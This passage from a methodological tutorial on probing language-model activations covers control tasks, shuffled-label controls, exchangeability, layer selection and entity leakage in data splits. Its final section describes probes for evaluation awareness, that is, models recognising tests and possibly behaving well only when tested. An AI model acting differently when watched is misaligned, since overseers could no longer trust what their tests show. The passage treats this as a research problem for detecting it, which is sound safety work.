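$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $x$ are the activations, $y$ the labels and $\theta_i$ the probe's weights after training on the first $i$ blocks. A probe that learns the task from a few examples saves bits from early on. One that has to learn the tag of each word separately keeps paying for new words.

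Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo on Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the tags without a probe would have taken about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
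| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense, since each word has one vector and one random tag across all sentences, but may have several real tags. The random tags still took many more bits to learn, so description length separates the two tasks. Of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter descriptions for the real tags.

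Their variational method also removes unneeded parts of the probe. On the first contextual layer, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitable probe size by trial and error.

Description length also helps to rank ELMo's layers. The real tags took fewer bits to encode from the first layer than from the second, so part of speech is easier to extract from the first, as its slightly higher accuracy had suggested. The random tags took far more bits from the second layer, which confirms that word identity is harder to extract there. Subtracting the bits for the real tags from the bits for the random tags would again put the second layer ahead, for the same reason as with selectivity.

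The measure also showed a larger effect of training than accuracy did. On another collection of text, probes predicted 97.8% of part-of-speech tags correctly from ELMo's first layer and 95.7% from a copy with trained word vectors and random weights above them. The online code was 192 kilobits for ELMo and 294 kilobits for the copy, about 50% longer.

The number of bits still depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data, and the two codes can give different lengths. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes and cites earlier work by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier, who found that variational codes often overstate the length considerably. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the two codes gave similar results.

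### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang describe a control task as one that only the probe itself can learn. If the network contributed nothing, a probe's control accuracy would be about the same for any network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that needs no separate probe, in which 200 learned vectors are placed in front of the text and the language model itself outputs the tag.

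| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Reset GPT-2, real tags | Reset GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Two-layer network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

On trained GPT-2, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, so it is the worst by Hewitt and Liang's criterion. But on the reset network it scores barely higher than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the control task. Accuracy on the random tags fell by 13, 24 and 67 points when they reset the network, although the methods had not changed.

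A probe must recognise a word before it can recall the word's random tag, so control accuracy also depends on how easy the word is to read from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's results show the same dependence in the opposite direction, since the random tags were easier to learn from their untrained network than from ELMo. That network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset everything and trained each method for only one pass through the data. Random embeddings still give different words different vectors, so the ordinary probes would probably have done better on the reset network with more training.

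Selectivity is therefore a fair way to compare two probes on the same activations. Comparisons between layers or networks are safer if they report the accuracies on the real and random labels separately, because a change in either accuracy can produce the same difference in selectivity.

### Selectivity in recent studies

Barez and colleagues still recommended selectivity in 2026, but many recent experiments, including the studies of emotions in Llama and of drug molecules, shuffle the labels among the examples instead. One reason is that a control task needs units, such as words, that recur with the same label. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

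The two controls measure different things. A probe trained on permuted labels learns nothing that carries over to new examples, so its test score falls to about chance, as in the emotion study, even if it is very good at memorising words. A low score on this control therefore does not show whether the probe learned the real labels word by word.

The researcher with the 1,000 sentences could adapt the control task to tense by randomly assigning "past" or "present" to each main-verb form, such as "walked", and giving every sentence with that form the same label. If a new probe trained on these labels got 88% of the test sentences right, her original probe could have reached 90% by learning verb forms one at a time. If the new probe got 55%, memorising main verbs would explain little of the 90%, though the original probe might still have learned that "yesterday" goes with the past.

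## Shuffled labels, dependent examples and the choice of layer

The researcher with the 1,000 sentences can run another control without a second network or a text classifier. She keeps the activations, shuffles the 500 "past" and 500 "present" labels among the sentences, and fits a new probe, which should get about half of the 200 test sentences right. By repeating this a hundred times, she learns what scores her procedure produces when labels and activations are unrelated. She can then rank the real 90% among those scores, as she would among the scores of random networks.

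### What shuffling tests

Shuffling the labels tests only whether the labels are unrelated to the activations. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's random labels, which are fixed for each word, shuffled labels are unrelated to any feature of the input, so memorising them does not help on the test set.

A probe that detects a confound can easily pass a shuffled-label control. Suppose the past-tense sentences are longer, and the probe reaches 90% accuracy by detecting only length. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to length as well as to tense, so the control's accuracy falls to 50%. The 40-point margin would be the same if the probe had detected tense.

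*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) probed five models for judgements about blame, such as whether a person in a story had acted intentionally. Probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance in all five models. A TF-IDF classifier that used only the story was a harder test, and the real probes beat it across most layers in only the three largest models. In the two smallest, word counts might do about as well as the probes, and the shuffled-label test did not reveal this.

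The names of the two controls also get mixed up. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border. They permuted the labels ten times, called this a control task and reported the difference in accuracy as selectivity. The probes scored 81–87% and the controls 49–52%. The difference of 30 to 37 points is close to the margin over guessing and doesn't show how well the probes could memorise countries.

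Shuffling is better at exposing mistakes in the procedure. If the researcher had first picked the 20 coordinates that best matched tense across all 1,000 sentences, including the test sentences, her real score would be too high. A probe trained on shuffled labels would then also score above 50%, which would reveal the error, but only if she picked new coordinates after every shuffle rather than keeping the original 20.

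### Exchangeability

A shuffled dataset is a fair comparison only if it could have occurred. The formal condition is exchangeability: if the labels really are unrelated to the activations, every reordering of them must have been equally likely. For labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and any permutation $\pi$,

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = P(y_{\pi(1)}, \dots, y_{\pi(n)}).$$

Independent draws from one population satisfy this. Sentences from the same book usually do not.

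Suppose the 1,000 sentences came from 20 novels, 50 from each, with ten novels written in the past tense and ten in the present. A probe could learn to recognise each novel by its characters' names and get nearly every sentence in a random test set right. Shuffling the labels among sentences gives 50% accuracy, which makes the real score look impressive. But shuffling mixes both labels within every novel, which could not happen in the real data because all sentences from a novel share a label.

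The labels vary by novel, so the novel is the unit to shuffle. The researcher should deal out ten "past" and ten "present" labels among the 20 novels and give all 50 sentences of a novel the same label. The probe can still recognise the novels, so it will again score close to 100%, and the real score no longer stands out. For this purpose she has 20 labels, not 1,000. (She also needs a split that keeps each novel on one side, since the random one leaks.)

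The border probes raise a similar problem, because pairs such as France–Spain and France–Germany share a country. A probe could do fairly well by learning which countries have many neighbours. Shuffling labels among pairs destroys that regularity along with every other. Shuffling whole countries instead, so that France gets Kenya's neighbours and Kenya gets another country's, would preserve it and show how much of the 81–87% it could explain.

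### Position in a chain of reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shows how a control can keep one suspected confound and remove the rest. Its probes predict whether an activation from written-out reasoning is "recovering", meaning that patching it into another run produces the right answer. Position is the suspected confound because early activations recover more often.

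Most of the 25 tasks had 250 questions, so there are up to 250 activations at, say, the tenth token, one from each question. Imagine that 75 of them are recovering. The study's "origin" control draws one random label for the tenth token and gives it to all 250. Its "within-position" control keeps the 75 real labels but deals them out again among the 250 activations, so the tenth token keeps its success rate while the questions that succeed there become random. (The study did this separately within each cross-validation fold.)

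| Labels | Mean AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | Mean AUROC, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words. It measures how well the probe can identify an activation's position and map that position to an arbitrary label. The within-position control measures how much position helps to predict the real labels. For Llama, position raises the AUROC only from 0.5 to 0.552, while the real probes reach 0.836. The gap between the real and control scores is the within-position selectivity, which is 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Shuffling labels among all activations would have given an AUROC of about 0.5 and hidden the small contribution of position.

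The smallest of the 50 within-position margins is 0.042, for Qwen on a task about judging causes. The probe there had an AUROC of 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across folds, so this margin could easily be due to chance.

The question itself remains a possible confound. Recovery may occur at most positions for some questions and at hardly any for others. The within-position control shuffles the labels across questions at each position, which breaks the link between a question and its success rate, so a probe that only estimated how easy a question is would outperform the control. The study tested each probe on questions absent from its training data, which prevents the probe from relying on memorized questions, but it could still detect how difficult the new ones are. Shuffling the labels among the activations of each question would test for this, because every question would keep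 its own success rate.

### Signals that drift

Neuroscientists have met the same problem in recordings made over time. In 2021 Guido Meijer reported that 70% of the neurons in a set of mouse recordings correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. The report was satire, as The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains, but the correlations were in the data. Neural activity and cryptocurrency prices both changed slowly, and two slowly changing series often rise or fall together by chance. Similarly, if an electrode slips after the first 100 trials of an experiment, that is enough to make a neuron seem to respond more strongly to whatever condition those trials had.

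Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that such accidents undermined a well-known finding. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action values, the rewards an animal expects from each of its options. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random and paired them with action values from an unrelated simulation. The standard analysis classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, compared with the slightly under 10% expected by chance. It also identified 42% of the simulated neurons that did follow an action value, so it could not tell the two kinds apart.

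Real neurons gave similar results. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings with simulated action values unrelated to them, the analysis identified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as representing those values. Doubling the number of trial blocks did not help. Shuffling a neuron's spike counts within each block, a remedy proposed by an earlier team, did not help either, because it left some of the slow correlation in place.

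One proposed remedy for spurious correlations between slowly drifting signals is to compare a neuron's correlation with the action values from its own session against its correlations with values from other sessions, which drift in the same way but cannot have influenced it. In recordings from the rat basal ganglia, this reduced the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. The test is also less sensitive, and detected only 29% of the genuine action-value neurons in a simulation. The other remedy is to mix trials with different reward probabilities at random and relate each neuron's firing to those probabilities. In simulations, this design detected 59% of the genuine action-value neurons and misclassified 8.5% of the neurons whose firing drifted randomly, about what chance would give. A later paper in the dispute, *Robust and distributed neural representation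 of action values*, accepts that slow fluctuations in both firing and action values make a genuine correlation hard to demonstrate.

Held-out data does not solve the problem either. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials and tried to predict two variables unrelated to them. One switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials, and the other drifted. This is how often the neurons predicted test trials better than a guess that ignored them:

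| Test trials | Switching variable | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Always later than the training trials | 1% | 61% |

When test trials are chosen at random, nearly every one is close in time to training trials with almost the same neural activity and target value. Testing on whole blocks of consecutive trials reduces the advantage this gives the decoder but does not remove it.

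Harris therefore defines a correlation between two time series as a relation that holds across repetitions of the experiment, not across the moments of one session. The most reliable of the tests he compares works only if the experimenter generated the target by a known random rule. She draws many new sequences from the same rule, refits the predictor to each, and checks whether the real sequence is easier to predict than the new ones. If she had no control over the target, she can pair each session's neural activity with another session's behaviour. Harris recommends at least five sessions, because five can be paired in 120 ways. A third factor can still mislead this test, for example if the recordings and the animal's performance both get worse from day to day.

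A researcher with only one session can shift one series in time against the other and check whether the true alignment gives the best prediction. This test is safe if one of the series is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not depend on when the session began. In Harris's simulations, the cautious version of the test gave a false positive in under 3% of cases. The common shortcut of wrapping the end of a series round to its beginning did much worse, because the join creates a jump that makes the shifted data artificially hard to predict.

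These tests also apply to language models when the examples are successive tokens. Suppose a researcher has one transcript of 10,000 tokens in which the model plays a villain from token 3,000 to token 6,000. A probe could recover the villain label from almost anything that changes slowly along the transcript, such as its topic, and adding more tokens from the same transcript would do little to rule this out. With several transcripts, she can swap whole label sequences between them. If she chose the switch points at random, she can redraw them by the same rule.

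### The best of many layers

So far the researcher has probed one layer. If her model has 32, she will probably probe them all and report the best, and that gives luck 32 chances. Suppose no layer carries any information about the target, and that she tests each one at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81.$$

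Real layers are far from independent. Each adds to the activation it receives from the one before, so probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes. If all 32 layers were identical, the probability would be 5%. The true figure normally lies between 5% and the figure for independent layers, and depends on the model and the data.

The best score across layers also overestimates accuracy. On 200 balanced test sentences, a single probe that performs at chance scores 50% on average, but the best of 32 such independent probes averages about 57% and exceeds 60% roughly one time in twenty. This bias doesn't undermine a score of 90%, but it matters a good deal for a score of 58%, and for a claim that a variable "peaks" at layer 17 when layers 15 to 20 score within a point or two of one another.

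Brain imaging has a much larger version of this problem. A typical scan divides the brain into 130,000 small volumes, or voxels, and the usual analysis tests each one. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, point out that at least one false positive is then almost certain. Even at a strict threshold of one in a thousand, 130 voxels would pass by chance on average. They scanned a dead salmon to demonstrate this. According to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), they asked the fish what emotion the person in each photograph was feeling, and their uncorrected analysis found voxels that appeared to respond.

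*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the dead salmon demonstration on a BERT model with random weights. It takes 300 film reviews, finds the main directions along which the activations vary at each layer, and tests each direction for a correlation with the reviews' sentiment. Several correlations are significant at the 5% level, but according to the paper they probably would not survive a correction for multiple tests. The analogy with the salmon is incomplete because a random network's activations still carry information about the words in the review, and a probe that uses this information would remain significant after any such correction.

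The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, for each layer. It is valid however the layers are related, but it is too strict when they are similar. Combining it with shuffling also takes a lot of computation, because a $p$-value that low requires at least 639 shuffles, and therefore more than 20,000 probes across the 32 layers.

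Choosing the layer on separate data makes the correction unnecessary. The researcher could fit all 32 probes on 600 sentences, choose the best layer on another 200, and use the last 200 only to score that layer. She then makes only one test, and the search doesn't inflate its score. The study of ten emotions in Llama did much the same when it chose layer 11 by cross-validation on the training descriptions. Splitting the data leaves fewer sentences for each purpose. The three sets must also be independent, so here too, all sentences from one novel have to go in the same set.

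Alternatively, she can use all her data and make the search part of the control. For each shuffle $b$ she fits probes at every layer to the same shuffled labels, and keeps only the best score:

$$M_b = \max_{\ell}\, T_\ell^{(b)}.$$

She then compares her real best score with these maxima rather than with the shuffled scores at the winning layer alone. Because each shuffle uses the same labels for all 32 layers, the maxima account for similarity between layers. If the layers are nearly identical, the best of the 32 shuffled scores is barely higher than any one of them, so the test is less strict. With 99 shuffles she needs 3,168 probes, which take little compute if they are logistic regressions on saved activations.

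The same applies to every other choice a researcher makes by looking at scores. Trying five token positions and three kinds of probe at each of 32 layers makes 480 attempts, and she should repeat all of them for each shuffle. Reporting the scores for every layer also helps readers judge how much the choice of layer mattered. The chain-of-thought study probed three layers in each model and reported the middle one in its main results. The AUROCs were 0.819, 0.836 and 0.838 for Llama and 0.795, 0.796 and 0.794 for Qwen, so picking the best of the three would have raised the reported figures by at most 0.002.

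## When the probe recognises the entity instead of the quantity

When the target is a quantity that belongs to a person, such as a birth year, every sentence about that person has the same label, just as the sentences of one novel shared a tense. A probe can then score well by recognising each person and outputting a memorised year. This resembles memorising a tag for every word, except that the probe memorises a value for each entity, which may be a person, a city or a number.

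### A hundred people with random birth years

In this invented example, a researcher writes 20 sentences about each of 100 made-up people, without mentioning any dates. She draws a birth year between 1900 and 1999 at random for each person, so no language model could have learned these years in training or inferred them from the sentences. She runs the 2,000 sentences through a model, saves a 768-number activation for each one, and fits a ridge regression to predict birth year from the activations.

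Suppose that the activations for one person's sentences scatter around an average vector $v_p$, which differs from person to person. To return the right year for everyone, the probe needs weights that satisfy

$$w \cdot v_p = y_p \quad \text{for } p = 1, \dots, 100,$$

where $y_p$ is the person's birth year minus the average birth year. These are 100 equations with 768 unknowns. Unless the vectors happen to be linearly dependent, a solution exists whatever the years are, just as Cover's linear rule can fit any labels when there are no more points than dimensions. The solution with the smallest weights is

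$$w = V^\top (V V^\top)^{-1} y,$$

where $V$ has one row for each person.

The researcher can split the sentences in two ways. The expected scores below assume that the vectors are normally distributed, and that each person's vectors vary around their average half as much as those averages vary between people.

| Split | Training data | Test data | R-squared | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
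| Random | About 16 sentences about each of the 100 people | The other 4 or so about each | 0.96 | 6 years |
| Grouped by person | All sentences about 80 people | All sentences about the other 20 | −0.16 | 31 years |

Guessing the average year for everyone would be off by 29 years. On the random split, the probe can do better just by recognising people whose years it was fitted to. On the grouped split, the vectors are unrelated to any in the training data, so the probe predicts roughly the average year plus noise, which is slightly worse than guessing the average.

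Writing more sentences about the same people would make the problem worse, because the probe could then estimate each $v_p$ more precisely. Adding people helps, because once they outnumber the dimensions, the equations usually have no exact solution. A linear rule can then reproduce only about $768/n$ of the variance in the random years of $n$ people, which is 77% for 1,000 people and 8% for 10,000. Larger models leave more room for this kind of lookup. With activations of 8,192 numbers, a linear rule could still reproduce about 82% of the variance for 10,000 people.

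Shuffling the years among the 100 people would expose the lookup, because the probe would still score 0.96. As with the novels, shuffling them among the sentences would not expose it.

### When recognising the entity helps

The lookup needs activations that identify the entity, and labels that are related across the entity's examples. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the labels of two examples of the same entity. Someone who knows $k$ other labels of that entity, and nothing else about the example, can explain at most this share of the variance with a linear rule:

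$$R^2 = \frac{k\rho^2}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

For birth years, the correlation $\rho$ between the labels of two examples about the same entity is 1, so one training sentence about a person is enough to predict the label. If $\rho$ is 0, recognising the entity does not help. With $\rho = 0.3$ and 16 training examples per entity, recognising the entity can explain 26% of the variance in the label. When examples come in pairs with opposite labels, $\rho$ is −1, and a predictor can get the answer by reversing the partner's label. Published cases cover most of this range.

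Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, asked language models to choose between two candidates in questions about scientists, and trained classifiers to predict whether the chosen answer was correct. Their dataset, ScientistQA, has several questions about each person. A model might get nearly everything right about one scientist and regularly confuse another with a rival, so the labels within a person are probably correlated. One classifier, a small neural network that reads Llama-3.1-8B's activations, had an AUROC of 0.808 on the full dataset with a random split, but 0.626 when no person appeared in both the training and test sets, a loss of almost 60% of its margin over chance. On the questions for which a separate test showed that the model had the necessary facts, the same change of split lowered the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.765.

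The exact size of this leak is uncertain. The paper's text gives the last figure as 0.730 instead of 0.765, and the random split used a single test set while the grouped split used five-fold cross-validation. The paper's table shows similar drops for Mistral and Qwen models, although the text says this comparison was never completed for them.

A second classifier in the same study lost much less. It relies heavily on how the model's preference between the two candidates shifts when words are removed from the question. On the questions with known facts, its AUROC fell from 0.917 with the random split to 0.908 with the grouped one. Both classifiers had the same opportunity to recognise people, so the dataset alone is not enough to work out how much a leaky split inflates a score.

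The grouped score was the better guide to how well a probe would catch wrong answers in practice. Tong and colleagues also tested probes of the first kind, trained only on scientists, on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The AUROC was 0.677 on one set of questions and 0.753 on another. These sets differ from ScientistQA in difficulty as well as subject, but both results are close to the grouped figure and far from 0.904.

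### Pairs with opposite labels

Leakage can also push a score below chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes on NQ-Swap, a dataset about conflicts between a text and what a model remembers. Each example has two versions of a passage, one that contains the usual answer and one that replaces it with another name or date of the same type. The probes had to tell from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations which version the model had read.

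When individual rows were split at random, the probe at layer 8 was right only 24.4% of the time. When both versions of each example were kept together in either the training set or the test set, it was right 56% of the time. The two versions share a question and almost all of the passage, so their activations are nearly the same. A probe that has learned to label one version "conflict" tends to give the other the same label, which is always wrong because the two versions have different labels.

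If a fifth of the rows are held out for testing, about four in five of those have their partner in the training data. A probe that recognised only the question would get all of these wrong and half of the rest right, giving an accuracy of 10%. Deeper layers encode the conflict more clearly, and the best of them reached about 88% with the proper split. Yen concludes that held-out accuracy under the leaky split is useless for choosing a layer, because the leak and the signal change together across layers.

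A grouped split barely changed the probe scores in a study with a similar design. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and silently replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Linear probes distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.99. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 for each of the five models. Recognising the problem could not raise the score, because every problem occurs in both a clean and a corrupted version. It could lower the score if a probe trained on one version gave the same label to the other, but this had no noticeable effect, presumably because the corruption was so easy to detect at the chosen layers.

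This control removes one kind of overlap, but the same templates still occurred in the training and test folds because Goel and colleagues generated their 500 problems from 12 templates by changing the numbers. They also trained probes on four kinds of error, such as an answer ten times too large or a wrong unit, and tested them on a fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every case, which makes it unlikely that the probe had learned a separate cue for each kind of error. Splitting the problems by template would have tested whether the probe generalises to new templates, though with only 12 groups.

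In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) broke 57,903 scientific papers into claims, methods, results, evidence and implications, and trained a network on the resulting graph. They expected leakage of the paper's identity, but in one of their checks they measured it at +0.0003 and called it absent.

They also measured how much the vectors varied from paper to paper, which affects whether a probe can recognise a paper. In the inputs to their network, the paper accounted for 86.05% of the variance and the type of passage, such as method or result, for 0.40%. In the trained network's representations, the shares were 0.39% and 99.61%. A low share for the paper makes it harder for a probe to recognise the paper but does not rule this out, because a probe can put large weights on directions with little variance. Comparing the random and grouped scores is a more direct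 test, and it takes little more than fitting the probe a second time.

### Numbers are entities too

If the target is a relation between two entities, keeping each pair on one side of the split is not enough. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" They used 1,000 pairs of numbers between 2 and 99, each in both orders, and trained probes to predict the correct answer. By the end of Pythia's training, the probes were right at least 99% of the time, but they were already right 86–89% of the time, depending on the wording of the question, when the model's weights were still random.

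He and colleagues had kept both orders of a pair in the same fold, so the probe never saw 64 and 84 together in training and again in the test. It did see 64 with other numbers, and 84 with others again. This allows a simple strategy. The probe gives every number a value $s$ and predicts that the first number is greater if

$$s(\text{first}) - s(\text{second}) > 0.$$

The probe can work out a value for each number from the training pairs, much as someone can rank football teams from match results. Each number occurs in about 20 of the 1,000 pairs, which is enough for a rough ranking. The untrained network only needs to supply a consistent vector for each number and some trace of the order within the pair, and random layers preserve both fairly well. He and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they describe the high initial scores as consistent with it and therefore do not take the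 probes' success as evidence that Pythia encodes the comparison.

To test this, one would withhold numbers instead of pairs. If 20 of the 98 numbers were set aside, about 630 of the 1,000 pairs would contain only training numbers and about 40 would contain only test numbers. The remaining 330 or so would contain one of each and be left out of both sets. More test pairs would be easy to make, since the 20 numbers form 190 possible pairs. A probe on the untrained network should then fall to chance, because the vector for 57 has no particular relation to those for 56 and 58. A probe on the trained network should keep working if training has arranged the numbers by size.

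In the same study, He and colleagues tested whether categories of words, such as animals, were decodable from the rows of the unembedding matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for each token. "Dog" with and without a capital letter are different tokens with similar rows. With a random split, 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant of the same word in the training data. Keeping variants on the same side of the split lowered the median accuracy across 35 categories in Pythia-160M only from 87.4% to 84.1%, where chance was 50%. But one category, nouns that name relations, had 24 tokens and only 14 different words. Its accuracy was exactly at chance throughout training when variants were kept together, so they had produced all of its above-chance accuracy under the random split.

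### Choosing the groups

Whoever splits the data must decide what counts as the same entity, and a bad choice will not raise a software error. Grouping by pair left the same individual numbers on both sides of the split, as grouping by problem did with templates. Splitting sentences about people by name would treat "Marie Curie" and "Madame Curie" as different entities, although they should stay together. Members of a family or research group may also share enough facts to need grouping. The right level of grouping depends on the claim. A claim about people in general must be tested on people who are not in the training set. A random split of messages is reasonable for a monitor that will only be used on the same 100 customers, provided that their old messages stay representative.

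The grouped test set contains fewer independent examples than it appears to. With $m$ examples per entity, $n$ test examples are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating an average. In the invented example, the 400 test sentences about 20 people therefore count as 20 when the target is a birth year. Error bars should come from resampling whole people, not sentences. Yen did this for a probe that detects claims in which a model has contradicted its source. The 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.866–0.939 when he resampled people and 0.863–0.940 when he resampled claims. The two hardly differ because the 67 positive claims concerned 63 different people.

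### Other attributes of the same entity

A probe that predicts birth year for unseen people may still be decoding other facts that correlate with it, such as the year they died, the schools they attended, the wars they lived through or a first name that was fashionable when they were born. These correlations also hold in the test set, so a grouped split doesn't control for them.

Suppose the researcher switches to real people who were born between 1900 and 1999 and have died. Their birth years have a standard deviation of 29 years. If their lifespans have a standard deviation of 15 years and are unrelated to the year of birth, a probe that reads only the year of death can reach

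$$R^2 = \frac{29^2}{29^2 + 15^2} \approx 0.79$$

for the year of birth, on people it has never seen. If she instead samples people evenly from the past 2,000 years, the spread of birth years is so much larger that the same probe would explain more than 99.9% of the variance. A wide range of values makes for a striking plot, but it also makes neighbouring attributes almost impossible to tell apart.

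A probe's errors can show which attribute it relies on. If a probe for birth year actually relies on the year of death, its predictions will be too late for long-lived people and too early for short-lived people. If the errors are unrelated to lifespan, the probe is unlikely to be relying on the year of death. Researchers can only check the rival attributes they think of, and a language model's activations probably contain many others.

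Places have the same problem, because a town's coordinates correlate with its country, language and climate. Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset has only one example per place, so their probe could not succeed by memorising individual towns. But it could learn one location for each country, and putting every town in the middle of its country makes a fair map of the world. They therefore also held out every place in a given country, state or borough from training, then tested the probes on that region. The predictions were clearly worse than on a random split, though better than chance. The probes tended to put the held-out region in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They did not think it ruled out a set of overlapping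 regional features. Holding out a region is also a harsher test than holding out a town, because the probe may have to extrapolate beyond its training data.

### Whether failure on unseen entities counts against the network

If a probe for real birth years works on new sentences about the people in its training data but fails on everyone else, a sceptic would conclude that the network does not represent birth years and that the probe has memorised a list of people and their years. A defender could reply that birth years are arbitrary facts, which a network can only store one person at a time, so we should expect the probe to fail on unseen people.

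The defender is right about people whose birth years the network never learned, because no probe could recover a fact that is in neither the input nor the weights. The argument is much weaker for people whose birth years the network did learn but who were left out of the probe's training data. A network that can output the birth years of 100 people does so through the same unembedding matrix for all of them. However it stores each year, it has to convert them all into a common form by the last layer, at the token from which it answers. A probe trained at that layer and token on 80 of the people should therefore work on the other 20.

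In earlier layers, the network might identify the person at the end of the name and retrieve the birth year only when a question requires it. A probe at the name would then correctly fail on unseen people, because the year is not yet encoded there in a form shared across people. This failure is evidence against a common linear code for birth years at that layer and token, but it doesn't show that the network lacks the fact.

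The researcher can separate the possibilities by grouping people outside the probe's training data by whether the network gives their correct birth year when asked.

| What the probe reads | New sentences about training people | Unseen people, year known to the network | Unseen people, year not known to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's identity | High | About 0 | About 0 |
| The year, in a form common to all people | High | High | About 0 |
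| A correlated attribute that the name reveals | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The entries are the R-squared values expected if each explanation applied alone, but a real probe may well combine them. Among the unseen people, those whose birth years the network has learned are also more famous than the others and may come from different periods, which could affect the score.

A cleaner version would use invented people. The researcher trains the network further on texts that give random birth years for 200 made-up people, until it can state them all. She then fits a probe to the activations for 100 of them and tests it on the other 100. Names and writing styles can't help the probe, because she assigned the years at random. If the probe succeeds, the network represents newly learned years in a form shared across people at the place she probed. The same probe should fail on the network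 from before the extra training.

The extra training is practical. Tong and colleagues trained the last four blocks of three models on 50 pairs of fictional people, and found that more exposure to a fact about one person shifted the models' later choices towards that person. They had a different purpose and did not probe for quantities. If an experiment did probe for quantities after this kind of training, success would be more informative than failure, because a short burst of training may store facts differently from the months of training that produced the original model.

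The defender's argument hardly applies to numbers. A network that has learned anything general about numbers should place 57 between 56 and 58, because a number's size is not an arbitrary fact about it. A probe's failure on unseen numbers would therefore be stronger evidence against a representation of size than failure on unseen people is against a representation of birth years. Latitude is an intermediate case, since one can infer a good deal about a town's location from the towns near it.

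## When format or topic predicts the label

A grouped split doesn't remove a confound that is present in every group. Suppose every past-tense sentence in the invented dataset came from a novel and every present-tense one from an instruction manual. A probe could then reach 90% accuracy by distinguishing fiction from instructions, however the researcher divided the 1,000 sentences. She would need new past-tense sentences from manuals and present-tense sentences from novels.

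Probes for evaluation awareness have a severe form of this problem. A language model is evaluation-aware if it registers that someone is testing it. Such a model might behave well only during tests, so safety researchers want to read this awareness from its activations. Their examples of tests are mostly benchmark questions, and their examples of deployment (ordinary use) are mostly messages from real users. The two sets differ in format, topic, length and tone.

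### A probe for being tested

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They built their preferred probe from pairs of texts that ask the model whether it is aware of being evaluated and differ only in the answer, "(A) Yes" or "(B) No". The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for the two answers, and a new prompt's score is the average projection of its activations onto that direction.

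Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which mixes test prompts with real user requests. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions at the same layer, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had found meaningful features of evaluation and was not relying on spurious correlations. The probe also labelled most prompts as tests in three of four deception datasets, so they suggested that models may recognise current safety tests as artificial.

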